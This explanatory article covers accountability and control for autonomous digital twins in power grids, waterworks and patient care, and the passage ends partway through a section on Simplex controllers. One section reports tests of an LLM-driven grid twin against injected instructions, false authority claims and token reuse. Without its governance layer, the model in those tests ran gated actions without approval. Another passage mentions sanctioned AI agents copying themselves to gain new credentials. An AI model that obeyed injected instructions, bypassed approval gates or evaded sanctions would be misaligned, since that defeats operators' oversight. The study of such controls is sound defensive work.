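# Accountability for autonomous digital twins in energy grids, water networks and patient care

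## Digital twins that act, and what accountability means

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, such as a power line, a waterworks or a patient. Live data from the system keep the model up to date, and the model's output can influence the system in turn. According to the US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), the term emerged at NASA around 2010 for simulations that mirrored the life of a particular spacecraft or aircraft. Engineers and doctors have since applied it to wind farms, cities, tumours and human organs. Many twins only inform the people who run the system. Some also change settings on live equipment or adjust a drug dose, and somebody has to be accountable for the results of those actions.

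People use the term "digital twin" loosely. The usual classification, from Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018) in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorts systems by which data flows are automatic. In a digital model, a person enters any new data by hand; *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a design drawing of a car. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the physical system to the computer but not back, as with the speed and mileage on a car's dashboard. Nuclear facilities that keep their control systems off outside networks typically have no more than a digital shadow, according to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026). In a digital twin in the strict sense, data also flow back automatically, so a change in the computer changes the physical system. Kritzinger and colleagues found few publications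 on twins of this kind in 2018.

The National Academies use a looser definition. Two-way interaction is still central, but a person may carry the twin's output back to the physical system. If a program recommends a setting and an engineer enters it, the program is a twin under this definition but only a digital shadow under Kritzinger's. The looser definition suits questions of governance better because the dispute is over whether a twin should recommend actions or take them. An advisory twin recommends actions and leaves a person to carry them out. An autonomous twin carries out at least some actions without a person approving each one. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (Liu and David, 2026) also distinguishes between what a twin is able to do and what it is permitted to do. Some twins have no connection through which to act. Others have the connection and lack only permission,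 so moving them from advice to action may need no new engineering.

### One turn of the control cycle

An autonomous twin works in a closed loop, automatically repeating a cycle of measurement, decision and action. One such twin might manage a feeder, the line that carries electricity from a substation to the houses on a few streets. Many of the houses have solar panels and send their surplus power into the grid, which raises the voltage on bright afternoons. The twin sets an export cap, the most power that each house may send out, to keep the voltage below a ceiling of, say, 253 volts. The figures that follow are invented.

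The cycle begins with measurement. Twelve of the forty houses report their voltage, and one of the readings is ten minutes old. From these the software computes a state estimate, a picture of the feeder's present condition that fills in the twenty-eight silent houses from a model of the cables and the sunshine. Then it simulates the options. For the next quarter of an hour it predicts a peak of 255 volts at the far end of the line with a cap of 5 kilowatts per house, 252.5 volts with a cap of 4, and 250 volts with a cap of 3. The rule for choosing is to take the largest cap *c* for which

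V(*c*) + *m* ≤ 253

where V(*c*) is the predicted peak and *m* is a margin for error, here 1.5 volts. A cap of 4 kilowatts fails, since 252.5 + 1.5 = 254, so the software selects 3. To act, it sends that figure as a setpoint (the target value for a device) to the inverters that connect the panels to the line. Then the meters report again. If the voltage peaks at 251 instead of the predicted 250, the difference goes into the next estimate. If the difference persists, it points to model mismatch, a disagreement between the model or its data and the real feeder. Perhaps a cable is thinner than the records show.

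In this example, nobody measures the far end of the line, so the decision rests on an estimate and a margin. If the cable record is wrong, the software can execute every step correctly and still set the cap too high. The National Academies therefore want a twin's output to include the confidence level of its prediction. The loop can also run at very different speeds. The Academies' examples range from a wind farm controlled in real time to a cancer patient whose twin and treatment plan change only after a new scan.

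The harm a mistake can do depends on what the twin is allowed to change. A cap on solar exports that is too low wastes power and costs households money, and one that is too high can trip or damage equipment, but an engineer can correct either within seconds. At a waterworks, a twin might set the chlorine dose. Too little chlorine leaves bacteria alive, while too much spoils the taste and forms harmful by-products, and the water may travel for hours before anyone tests it at a tap. A twin of a person with diabetes might use readings from a glucose sensor under the skin to set the rate at which a pump delivers insulin. Nobody can remove the insulin once the pump has delivered it, and an overdose can cause seizures, coma or death.

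### How much a twin can do

*The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (San, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) grades twins on a scale from 0 to 5, where each level builds on the one below.

| Level | What the twin does | Example from medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Standalone | Represents a system without live data | An anatomical model with no measurements from the patient |
| 1. Descriptive | Combines live data into a current picture | A health profile from wearable sensors and records |
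| 2. Diagnostic | Detects faults and isolates likely causes | Detection of an abnormal heart rhythm |
| 3. Predictive | Forecasts future states, with their uncertainty | A forecast of health under the present treatment |
| 4. Prescriptive | Compares options and ranks recommendations | A simulation of alternative therapies or doses |
| 5. Autonomous | Selects and executes actions with minimal supervision | Closed-loop insulin delivery |

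Level 4 corresponds to an advisory twin and level 5 to an autonomous one. Accuracy alone does not put a system at the top of the scale. San and colleagues count weather models among the most sophisticated twins but place them at level 3 because the models do not act on the weather.

They place energy mainly at levels 2 and 3, and medicine largely at levels 1 and 2. Scarce data, incompatible record systems and a lack of long patient histories hold medicine back. These placements are specialists' judgements and are not based on a count of systems. Closed-loop insulin delivery is therefore an exception in medicine, and a narrow one, because it controls one quantity with one drug. Factories and process plants have gone further towards autonomy, but mostly with fixed rules and conventional controllers that correct a setting in proportion to the error, its accumulation and its rate of change.

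By Liu and David's definition, the insulin example may not be a digital twin. They hold that closed-loop control alone does not make a twin, because a controller need not contain a computational representation of the system it controls. That seems right for a device that simply delivers more insulin when glucose rises. It is less convincing for one that maintains a model of the patient's response, updates it from the sensor and chooses the dose by forecasting. Engineers call this technique model predictive control, and the National Academies list it among the older methods from which digital twins developed. The label matters little for governance, because both devices change the dose without a person's approval.

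San and colleagues use "agentic" for twins that can formulate goals and plan their own steps, and they keep the term separate from the capability scale. A level 5 twin may only execute a policy that engineers wrote, while part of a less capable twin may already plan within a small scope. *Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, January 2026) offers a fuller taxonomy with three dimensions. Agency may be external to the twin, internal to it, or distributed across people and machines. The coupling between twin and system may be loose, tight, or "constitutive", meaning that the two form a single new system. The model may be static, adapt its parameters, or reconstruct its own categories. These options give 27 combinations. The paper describes nine and sorts them into those that exist or are emerging, those at a threshold, and those that remain largely theoretical.

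If its model learns, the feeder twin fits the type the paper calls Active Steering, which belongs to the present group and has internal agency, tight coupling and an adaptive model. The paper's concern begins with the next type, the Governor, whose interventions continually reshape both the system and the model. The paper warns of "performative lock-in", in which measurement creates the reality it is supposed to measure. The feeder already shows a mild form of this problem. After a summer of caps, the records contain few sunny afternoons without one, so an auditor who wants to know whether the caps were necessary has little to compare them with.

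### Authority, limits and oversight

Proposals for governing twins rely on bounded authority, constrained intervention and human oversight, which are easy to confuse. The chlorine twin at the waterworks shows how they differ.

Bounded authority is a stated limit on which actions the twin may take, on what equipment and under what conditions. Here, it might let the twin change only the chlorine setpoint at one treatment tank, and only when two of three chlorine analysers are working and no maintenance is under way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent's authority must not exceed its delegator's. A shift operator who may not alter other chemicals therefore cannot authorise the twin to do so.

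*SCOPE-DT* (Roy, 2026) describes a mechanism for enforcing such a boundary. Software agents propose actions, and a separate service issues a permit for each one, recording the action, its target, and the data and services on which it depends. The permit can require all of these dependencies, any one of them, or a quorum such as two analysers out of three, and it lapses when something it relies on changes. In 288 simulated runs covering energy management in manufacturing, bank payments and insurance claims, unsafe actions got through in fewer than 1 per cent of proposals, compared with roughly 11 to 12 per cent when the system isolated only the part that had failed. However, the cases were computer-generated rather than drawn from a working plant, and the scheme needs accurate records of dependencies.

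Constrained intervention limits the size, rate and predicted effect of each permitted action at the moment the twin takes it. The chlorine twin might have to keep the dose between 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre and change it by no more than 0.1 milligrams per litre in 15 minutes. A gate, a check outside the deciding system that releases or blocks each proposed action, could also stop any change predicted to leave too little chlorine at the nearest tap. Without such limits, a twin could triple the dose in one step while acting within its authority. The twin also needs a boundary on that authority, because it could otherwise make small, gradual changes to a chemical that nobody meant it to control.

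Human oversight means that people set the twin's goals and can approve, watch, interrupt or override its actions. The plant's chemist sets the target chlorine level. An operator watches the dose and can stop the twin. Stopping it returns the plant to its fallback, a simple, tested mode such as a fixed dose per litre of flow. People can also respond to events that no rule anticipated, such as a phone call about a burst main. Oversight requires that they have time, skill and real power to act. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) likewise separates built-in constraints that a system cannot override from oversight by people with competence, training and authority. It accepts greater autonomy in critical infrastructure only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time.

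*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a twin for the control room of a high-voltage grid, in which a language model requests simulations and other operations. The model can request only what is on a whitelist, a control layer limits how requests are executed, and the human operators have an approval step and a permanent log. The software treats the model's output as data and never runs it as code, so no request can bypass these checks.

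### Who can be called to account

All these safeguards are ways of controlling a twin, but an organisation could have every one of them and still answer to nobody. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Orders, budgets and regulations also direct conduct, but they do not oblige anyone to explain it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) observes that his definition of accountability is now a common starting point in writing on AI.

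Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the chlorine twin overdoses a town's water, the water company is the actor and the drinking-water regulator is the forum. The company must supply its records and its reasons. The regulator can ask why the limits allowed such a high dose, reject the answer, and impose a fine or order a change. Under Bovens's definition, consequences must be possible but need not follow, and they may be informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum must also be specific. A water company that publishes every dose change on its website is transparent, which helps, but it is not yet accountable unless a particular person or body can demand an explanation.

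A hospital that uses a twin may face a court, a health inspectorate, a professional tribunal and the press, each with its own standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. There is also the problem of many hands, where several parties contribute to an outcome. For example, the vendor wrote the model, a contractor connected it, the hospital chose the limits and a nurse was on duty. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with this. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, or its head, or any member for the whole, or each individual for his or her own contribution. If an outside forum treats the organisation as the actor, it doesn't have to trace each person's part. Bovens finds individual accountability the most morally adequate when passing judgement, but for a twin it requires a detailed record of who set what.

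Accountability also differs from causal responsibility, which concerns what produced an outcome. A drifting sensor may have caused the overdose, but no one asks a sensor to justify itself. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats the political scientist Melvin Dubnick's example that a bus passenger who does not take the empty seat between two strangers may be a cause of their later marriage, but does not have to account for it. Conversely, a company director may have to account for a dose they had no part in setting. Establishing causes is still part of holding someone to account. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who lists it alongside applying standards to conduct and building the capacity to impose sanctions.

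Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. It is one consequence an accountable actor may face, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* treats it as a sub-concept of accountability. But liability and accountability can each occur without the other. An insurer may pay for damage without anyone explaining how it happened, and a minister may have to resign over conduct that broke no law.

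A digital twin is not an actor in Bovens's sense, because Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation, and a twin has nothing at stake in the forum's verdict. It can still supply part of what Bovens asks for, since its logs contain information and a twin with a language model can generate a reason for each dose and respond to follow-up questions. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) develops the point about actors from a literature review and 27 interviews with AI professionals. It argues that an AI system lacks legal personality, so nobody can sue, fine or imprison it, and that it lacks the capacity to understand or take in a punishment. One interviewee compared it to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the owner. The interviews show how practitioners think, but the argument is conceptual and does not depend on them. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) reaches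 the compatible position that there is no accountability without sanction, so the forum should question a responsible party about the AI. Engineers can retrain a faulty twin or switch it off, but people decide whether to do so, and a forum can question them about that decision.

Cranefield and Oren disagree. They think software agents could take part in accountability by explaining their actions and learning from the response. In their imagined earthquake relief mission, an operator questions a delivery robot about a late shipment, finds that it followed a rule about out-of-date maps, and changes the rule for all the robots. A digital twin's explanations could be useful in the same way. Yet when several drones later fail, the inquiry traces the failures to the operator, who had postponed maintenance without consulting a technician.

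Other proposals would change the law to hold the machine itself accountable. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the people behind AI agents will often lack information about the agents' true goals, so the law will need ways to give the agents themselves incentives. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points to maritime law, which can treat a ship as the defendant when its owner is out of reach, and suggests that AI agents might have to hold capital or insurance against the damage they do. It also concedes that an agent under sanction might copy itself and acquire new credentials. The ship analogy is weak for twins in grids, waterworks and hospitals, because an identifiable organisation nearly always owns or operates the equipment. Someone else would also have supplied any money held in the twin's name.

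Another risk, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns about, is that designers and operators may point to a system's autonomy to absolve themselves. Making a person formally responsible does not solve this if they lack the authority to intervene, a situation Nguyen and colleagues describe as "nominal responsibility". A night operator who must sign for the chlorine twin's decisions but cannot stop it would be in that position.

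There are four competing views on how to govern twins that act. The first is that a person should approve each intervention. The second is that the twin can act alone if enforced limits confine what it can do. The third is that the twin's authority should widen or narrow as conditions change, for instance when sensors fail or a storm arrives. The fourth is that no arrangement inside the control room is enough, and that institutions must build in accountability through named duties, records and outside forums. Proponents of these views disagree about whether people can catch a twin's mistakes in time, and whether limits still hold when the model behind them is wrong. They also draw different lessons from the automatic systems already running in grids, water networks and patient care, and disagree about who should answer when such a system does harm.

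## The view that a person should approve each intervention

On this view, a twin should recommend actions and a qualified person should decide whether to carry them out. Control rooms and hospitals already work largely this way. In North America, the operators who order switching on the high-voltage grid hold certificates from NERC, the body that sets the grid's reliability standards. In a hospital, a licensed clinician signs for a change of drug dose, even when software helped to calculate it. Supporters want to keep this arrangement as the software improves.

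Nine government agencies from seven countries have endorsed a version of this view. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partners. One partner, the US National Security Agency (2025), announced it on 3 December 2025. Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes, such as those at a dam or a wastewater plant. In this non-binding guidance, the agencies advise owners to limit how far AI actively controls such technology without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly for the process. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there.

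A US national laboratory and a Texas grid operator describe the division of labour between people and AI in similar terms. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes a future grid that uses machine learning "with human expertise in the loop". *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of recommendations that help operators decide faster. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to support operators in real time.

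Hardly anyone thinks a person should approve every automated intervention, so the dispute is about which kinds of automation need an approver. A protective relay disconnects a faulty power line in a fraction of a second without human approval, and the nine agencies do not object. They want any process under AI control to be able to revert to manual operation or to "traditional automation". Their concern is mainly with machine learning, language models and AI agents, whose behaviour can drift as conditions change and is hard to explain.

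### What an approver contributes

The first argument is that an operator who has a duty to keep people safe should also make the decision. "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," CISA and ASD's ACSC write, meaning physical safety around the equipment. An operator without the power to intervene has only the "nominal responsibility" that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

People also have information that the model lacks. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a woman in Utah who climbed onto a live transformer. Operators cut the power to protect her, which left more than 800 homes without electricity. A twin that tracked only voltages and currents would have found no reason to shut the transformer off. The same problem can arise less visibly in medicine. Suppose a twin of a patient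 on a blood thinner finds that the blood is clotting too fast and recommends a higher dose. The doctor asks and learns that the patient stopped taking the tablets a week ago. If the patient started taking them again at the higher dose, it could cause a dangerous bleed.

This argument is limited because the twin may also have information that the person lacks. Stewart and colleagues think that grid operation increasingly exceeds what people can process unaided, and that overworked operators are prone to misread complex situations. An approver who has a phone and can see the yard may still be unable to tell whether a plan involving forty lines is sound.

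The argument most directly about accountability is that approval gives a forum somebody to question. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, lists human involvement as one of five requirements for generative AI on the grid because it brings "expertise and accountability" into decisions. Stewart and colleagues warn that liability may be unclear when an AI-enabled device causes a disturbance, which is another instance of the problem of many hands. If a named operator approved the intervention, an inquiry can start by asking what the operator saw, what other options were on the screen, and why this one seemed right.

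However, an operator who approves an intervention can answer only for that approval. The operator cannot explain why the model ranked one plan above another, or why the vendor trained it on five years of data instead of ten. If an inquiry stops with the operator, the organisations that chose and built the system escape questioning, and the approval requirement has made accountability worse.

Finally, the agencies warn that people who rely on AI lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and they expect human involvement in decisions to preserve those skills. But accepting a proposed fix for an overloaded line gives an operator much less practice for a software failure than working out the fix.

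### GridOptions

A control-room tool at TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, is meant to leave human operators with real work to do. TenneT started a programme to develop control-room software that the market did not offer, and according to *GridOptions Tool* (2024), congestion was one of the main risks it had identified. A line is congested when more power would flow through it than it can safely carry. Operators can respond by paying power stations to change their output or by changing the grid's topology, which means opening and closing switches in substations to reroute the power. Switching is usually cheaper, but good combinations are hard to find because even thirty switches allow more than a billion configurations.

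GridOptions searches these configurations for the following day. It uses quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for a set of good plans that differ from one another rather than the single best one. In a hypothetical case, one plan might remove an overload completely with five switching operations, while another needs only one but leaves the line at 97 per cent of its limit. An operator who knows that a crew will be working in one of the substations tomorrow might prefer the second plan. To compare many plans quickly, the tool uses DC load flow, a simplified calculation of where the power goes. This calculation leaves out voltage levels, so it cannot show by itself whether a plan would push a voltage out of bounds.

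Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the design in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. An operator who receives a single recommendation can only accept or reject it, and may start doing one or the other out of habit. GridOptions instead gives evidence for and against a range of options, an approach known as evaluative AI. The operator has to compare the options, which should reduce both blind trust and blanket distrust.

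Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission operator. Viebahn and colleagues (2025) more cautiously call it one of the first. Jan Viebahn works for TenneT and co-wrote the Leyli-abadi paper, so neither account is fully independent. Viebahn and colleagues also studied the tool's user experience, but such a study cannot establish whether operators choose better plans with the tool than without it. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found topology optimisers partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but judged the technology to be at an early stage. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, observes that the first such tools remain in an assistance mode, providing context and recommendations.

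### From a review to a gate

With GridOptions, approval needs no enforcement, because nothing happens until the operator acts. Enforcement becomes necessary once software can start actions by itself, and eGridGPT, the platform that Choi and colleagues describe, is moving in that direction. An operator types a request, such as a study of how the grid would respond to a sudden fault. A language model then writes a short program that fetches the data and runs the right simulation. If the result shows outages spreading from one line to the next, the software can write another program to look for a remedy, such as a change in which power stations run. A digital twin tests the model's answer, and the operator then reviews the recommendation.

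That review is a procedure that people can skip. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Costas Mylonas, Magda Foti and Emmanouel Varvarigos compared seven earlier AI systems for power grids with their own. They found that the published account of eGridGPT included human validation but no gate that blocks execution until a person approves, and they found no mandatory human step in the other six accounts. Their own system, a twin of the Greek transmission grid, has such a gate. It sits with three other controls in a governance layer between the language model and the twin.

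The whitelist holds nine tools that retrieve measurements and notifications, describe the network, run simulations and start forecasts. The layer also rejects requests with invalid details, such as an impossible date. By default, it limits the model to five attempted actions per question so that the model cannot keep calling tools indefinitely.

Three of the nine tools count as having side effects and need approval. Suppose an operator asks what would happen if two particular lines failed. The model proposes the outage simulation and names the lines. The layer suspends the request and issues an approval token, a single-use permit tied to that user, session, tool and pair of lines. By default, the token expires after five minutes. The dashboard shows the operator the proposed simulation, and the operator has to confirm it with a separate action on the screen. Typing "yes" into the chat does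 not count. The layer then checks the token, marks it as used and runs the simulation.

Language models sometimes invent numbers, and the last control guards against this. The twin's solver, the program that does the electrical calculations, produces each result, and the layer labels it with its unit, time and source. The model receives a summary of these labelled facts and may refer to them only by label, such as F1 for the highest line loading. The layer then replaces the label with the figure. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the results instead.

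Mylonas and colleagues tested the system on 118 tasks. Of these, 62 were ordinary analytical questions and 12 required approval. Another 30 involved malformed requests, missing data or failing services, and 14 were attacks, which included false claims of authority, instructions hidden in the grid data and attempts to reuse a token. The main model, Mistral-Nemo, is small enough to run on a single graphics card. It attempted each task five times and completed 93.7 per cent of the 590 runs successfully. All four rules held in every run. The model proposed a forbidden tool 15 times under attack, and the layer blocked it each time.

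A second study ran the set three times on each of four models, for 1,416 runs. Success varied from 89.8 to 94.1 per cent, but no run broke a rule. If a rule holds in all of *n* independent runs, the lowest compliance rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 99.8 per cent for 1,416 runs. These runs were not really independent, since they repeated the same tasks, and the figure applies to this benchmark, not to a working control room.

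The most informative results come from taking the system apart. Each column below covers 354 runs.

| | Full system | Same model, no layer | Layer with a simple rule-based program in place of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that executed a gated action without approval | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Runs that exceeded the step budget | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Answers whose numbers all had support | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
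| Tasks completed successfully | 94.1% | 29.1% | 82.2% |

When the layer was removed, all 45 runs that should have needed approval went ahead without it. The same happened when Mylonas and colleagues switched off only the approval gate. This is unsurprising, but it shows that the model did not stop for approval by itself. The 29.1 per cent figure exaggerates the layer's contribution to useful work, because many tasks counted as successful only if the system produced an approval prompt or an error report that only the layer can generate. On the ordinary questions, the success rate was 92.5 per cent with the layer and 47.3 per cent without it, a smaller but still large gap.

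### What the Greek tests leave open

In the experiment, the test program approved the proposals in place of a human operator and then checked that the right action ran. The experiment therefore shows that gated actions do not run without approval, but it did not test whether a person would approve the right ones.

Some of the failures suggest why that matters. In three runs, the task was to simulate two failed lines, but the model proposed simulating only one. The gate worked as designed and held the proposal for approval exactly as the model had made it, so a person would have had to notice the missing line. In other runs, the model fetched the generation forecast when the question was about demand, or gave solar figures instead of wind. These were real results with correct labels, so they satisfied the rule on numbers, but they were not the figures requested. Mylonas and colleagues plan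 a control-room simulation to find out whether operators catch such mistakes.

The stakes were also low because the three gated tools, one outage simulation and two forecasts, do not move any switches. By the definitions used here, this is an advisory twin, and its gate controls which calculations it may start. Extending the gate to live equipment would need at least one more safeguard, because the token is tied to the details of the request but not to the condition of the grid. Five minutes makes little difference to a simulation, but if a line trips after a switching plan appears on the screen and before the operator approves it, the plan may be dangerous. The permits in Roy's SCOPE-DT would handle this better because they lapse when something they depend on changes.

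### Speed and routine

The obvious objection is that people are too slow. The feeder twin described earlier sets a new export cap every 15 minutes, which is 96 a day. An operator responsible for 200 such feeders would have to approve 19,200 caps a day, or one every four and a half seconds around the clock. The delay would come from the time the operator needs to read and judge each proposal, rather than from the software. In the Greek system, the governance layer's checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds to a request that took about two seconds in all, but the test had no operators, so it could not measure how long they would take.

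The other objection is that people would come to approve interventions without checking them. Choi and colleagues estimate that transmission operators in Texas, who normally see about 1,000 alarms a day, could have faced more than 100,000 a day, or more than one a second, during the winter storm of February 2021. Approval requests would add to these alarms.

One reply from supporters is to make the decision earlier. GridOptions works a day ahead, when an operator can spend half an hour comparing plans that would be impossible to assess during an emergency. Another is batching, where one approval covers a group of actions. The operator of the 200 feeders could approve tomorrow's schedule of caps for each feeder and make 200 decisions instead of 19,200. But each schedule still contains 96 caps, so batching reduces the number of approvals much more than the amount to check. It also commits the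 operator to a forecast, and somebody has to decide what happens when the afternoon is sunnier than expected.

Pre-approved plans go further. Grids already use remedial action schemes, in which engineers decide beforehand that, for example, a particular generator will disconnect at once if a particular line fails. The laboratory's 2019 model of the grid in western North America contains 265 of these schemes. Hospitals similarly use standing orders, in which a doctor authorises nurses to adjust a dose within a written protocol. These arrangements work because somebody examined the condition and the response in advance and can be held accountable for both. Accepting them is still a large concession for anyone who wants a person to approve each intervention, because the engineers have approved a bounded authority to act, and no one approves the particular intervention when the scheme operates.

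The most popular reply is to require approval only for actions with serious consequences. Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence functions may need manual conditions and a fallback, while functions such as a customer's energy report can tolerate more automation. They rank uses of AI by the damage an attack or failure could do. In their published examples, predicting when equipment needs maintenance ranks lowest, locating faults ranks higher, and autonomous real-time control of the grid ranks highest. For AI that changes control settings directly, the nine agencies similarly recommend points at which a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a disagreement with another sensor or a change in the state of the process.

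This would also help with the problem of routine, provided that designers apply it strictly. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* presents an alarm tool, from the same laboratory as eGridGPT, whose designers have not yet done so. The tool sorts through large numbers of alarms and asks the operator yes-or-no questions, such as whether to rerun a calculation or change the output of power stations. It could rerun the calculation without asking, because a mistake would waste only a few seconds of computing time. If both decisions need the same keystroke, the operator gets into the habit of saying yes.

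Sorting actions by their consequences fails when an action is both dangerous and urgent. Stewart and colleagues put real-time protection at the top of their ranking, but it is also the function that can least tolerate delay. They warn that manual work becomes a bottleneck in emergencies and slows the response to failures. Kroposki describes a future control room where operators make the decisions with better recommendations, but where there is also more automation, "especially in emergency condition". An insulin pump acts more slowly but presents the same difficulty, because it must adjust the dose all night while the patient is asleep. For actions like these, the choice is between fixed automation that engineers approved long in advance and a twin that decides for itself within limits.

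## The view that a twin may act alone within enforced limits

Supporters of this view want people to decide in advance what a twin may do and then let it act without approval for each action. Equipment or software outside the twin enforces the limits. For the feeder twin, an engineer would set the range of permitted export caps and a maximum voltage, and forbid any cap that might push the voltage above that maximum. The twin would then send its 96 caps each day without anyone approving them.

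Some actions are needed too quickly for a person to approve them first. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a near-accident over Arizona in May 2016, when an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and ordered the student three times to recover. During the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the nose up, ending the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had given the right order but had no way to carry it out. Electrical equipment can leave far less time to respond. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated microgrid, a small local grid, whose controller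 makes a new decision every 3.2 milliseconds.

Even when operators have time to approve thousands of small changes a day, approval soon becomes routine and adds little. An enforced limit applies equally to the first and last commands of a night shift. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats human approval of irreversible actions as a practical safeguard in high-stakes settings, but adds that it raises costs and slows the system down.

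Another argument for enforced limits is that it is hard to prove a neural network will always behave safely, and any proof lapses when somebody retrains the network. Hobbs and colleagues would instead verify a separate mechanism that overrides unsafe commands, an approach known as run time assurance. The mechanism is simpler than the controller, and engineers need not verify it again each time the controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller, because the mechanism is meant to supplement ordinary testing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to machines that contain large AI models. It separates capability from authority, so the AI can propose actions but has the authority to carry them out only while a monitor finds that the safety conditions hold.

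The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry body with more than 200 members, published a similar proposal in February 2026. *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, by Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, sets out ten "laws" for AI agents in places such as hospitals, factories and power grids. An agent proposes an action, a twin checks it against the rules of the domain, and only actions that pass go ahead. The software should be built so that no drug dose can exceed its protocol and no grid decision can breach a stability limit. The laws also require an emergency stop, human override and a fallback to simpler control. Van Schalkwyk works for a software vendor, and the paper carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the consortium's. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley report that twins already check agents' actions in production, but give no figures on how well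 they do it.

### Lists and caps

The simplest limit is a list of permitted actions. The whitelist in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* is one example, although it covers calculations rather than actions on live equipment. A list for live equipment might let a twin change a generator's output but not disconnect a hospital. It works only if the twin has no other way to control the equipment, such as its own password. A list does not limit how large a permitted change can be, so it needs caps as well.

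The chlorine twin already has caps on the size and rate of its changes. It could still raise the dose from 0.5 to 1.5 milligrams per litre, its full range, in ten steps of 0.1 over two and a half hours. A third cap, on cumulative change, would prevent that. With a daily limit of 0.3 milligrams per litre, for example, the twin would have to stop after three full steps and call the chemist. Insulin pumps have comparable caps on doses.

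A cap can also apply to an action's predicted effect. Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, built a twin for a planned type of nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt. A learned planner sets a power target for each hour, balancing demand against wear on the pumps. Before a target reaches the plant, a separate module simulates its effect and adjusts it if the flow in either cooling loop would fall too low or the salt leaving a heat exchanger would exceed 890 kelvin. In the plant's own controls, the speed of the control rods also limits changes in power to 5 per cent of its maximum per minute. The team tested the twin on a detailed simulation because no such plant was available. One adjusted target still led to a breach of the temperature limit because the module's faster model had predicted too low a temperature.

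### Simplex and shields

Blocking a command is safe only if the previous setting remains safe. If the voltage on a line is already climbing, something has to bring it down. The Simplex architecture provides a second controller for this purpose. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. An advanced controller runs the system most of the time, and a decision module hands control to a simple controller, which engineers have proved safe, before the advanced one can do harm. The simple controller does not have to perform well, and in a car it might only brake.

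The hard part is knowing when to switch, because the switch has to come while the simple controller can still rescue the system. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that the rules allow and states that are truly safe. A car two feet from a wall has not hit it, but at 100 miles an hour no brakes can prevent the collision. Similarly, suppose the level in a water tank is rising by 3 centimetres a minute and the inlet valve takes ten minutes to close. If the rise slows steadily as the valve closes, the level will climb another 15 centimetres. A tank with 20 centimetres to spare is safe, but one with 10 will overflow even if the valve starts closing immediately.

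In Damare and colleagues' microgrid, the advanced controller is a neural network that regulates the voltage of a solar inverter. The simple one is a droop controller, a conventional design that corrects the voltage in proportion to changes in power. The researchers derived a function *h* of the microgrid's condition that is positive only where the droop controller can keep the voltage within 3 per cent of its target. At each step, the decision module calculates *p*, the value that *h* would have after the network's next command, and switches if

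*p* − *e* ≤ 0

where *e* is the largest error that the prediction could contain. It also switches if the microgrid comes too close to the edge of the range in which that error bound is valid.

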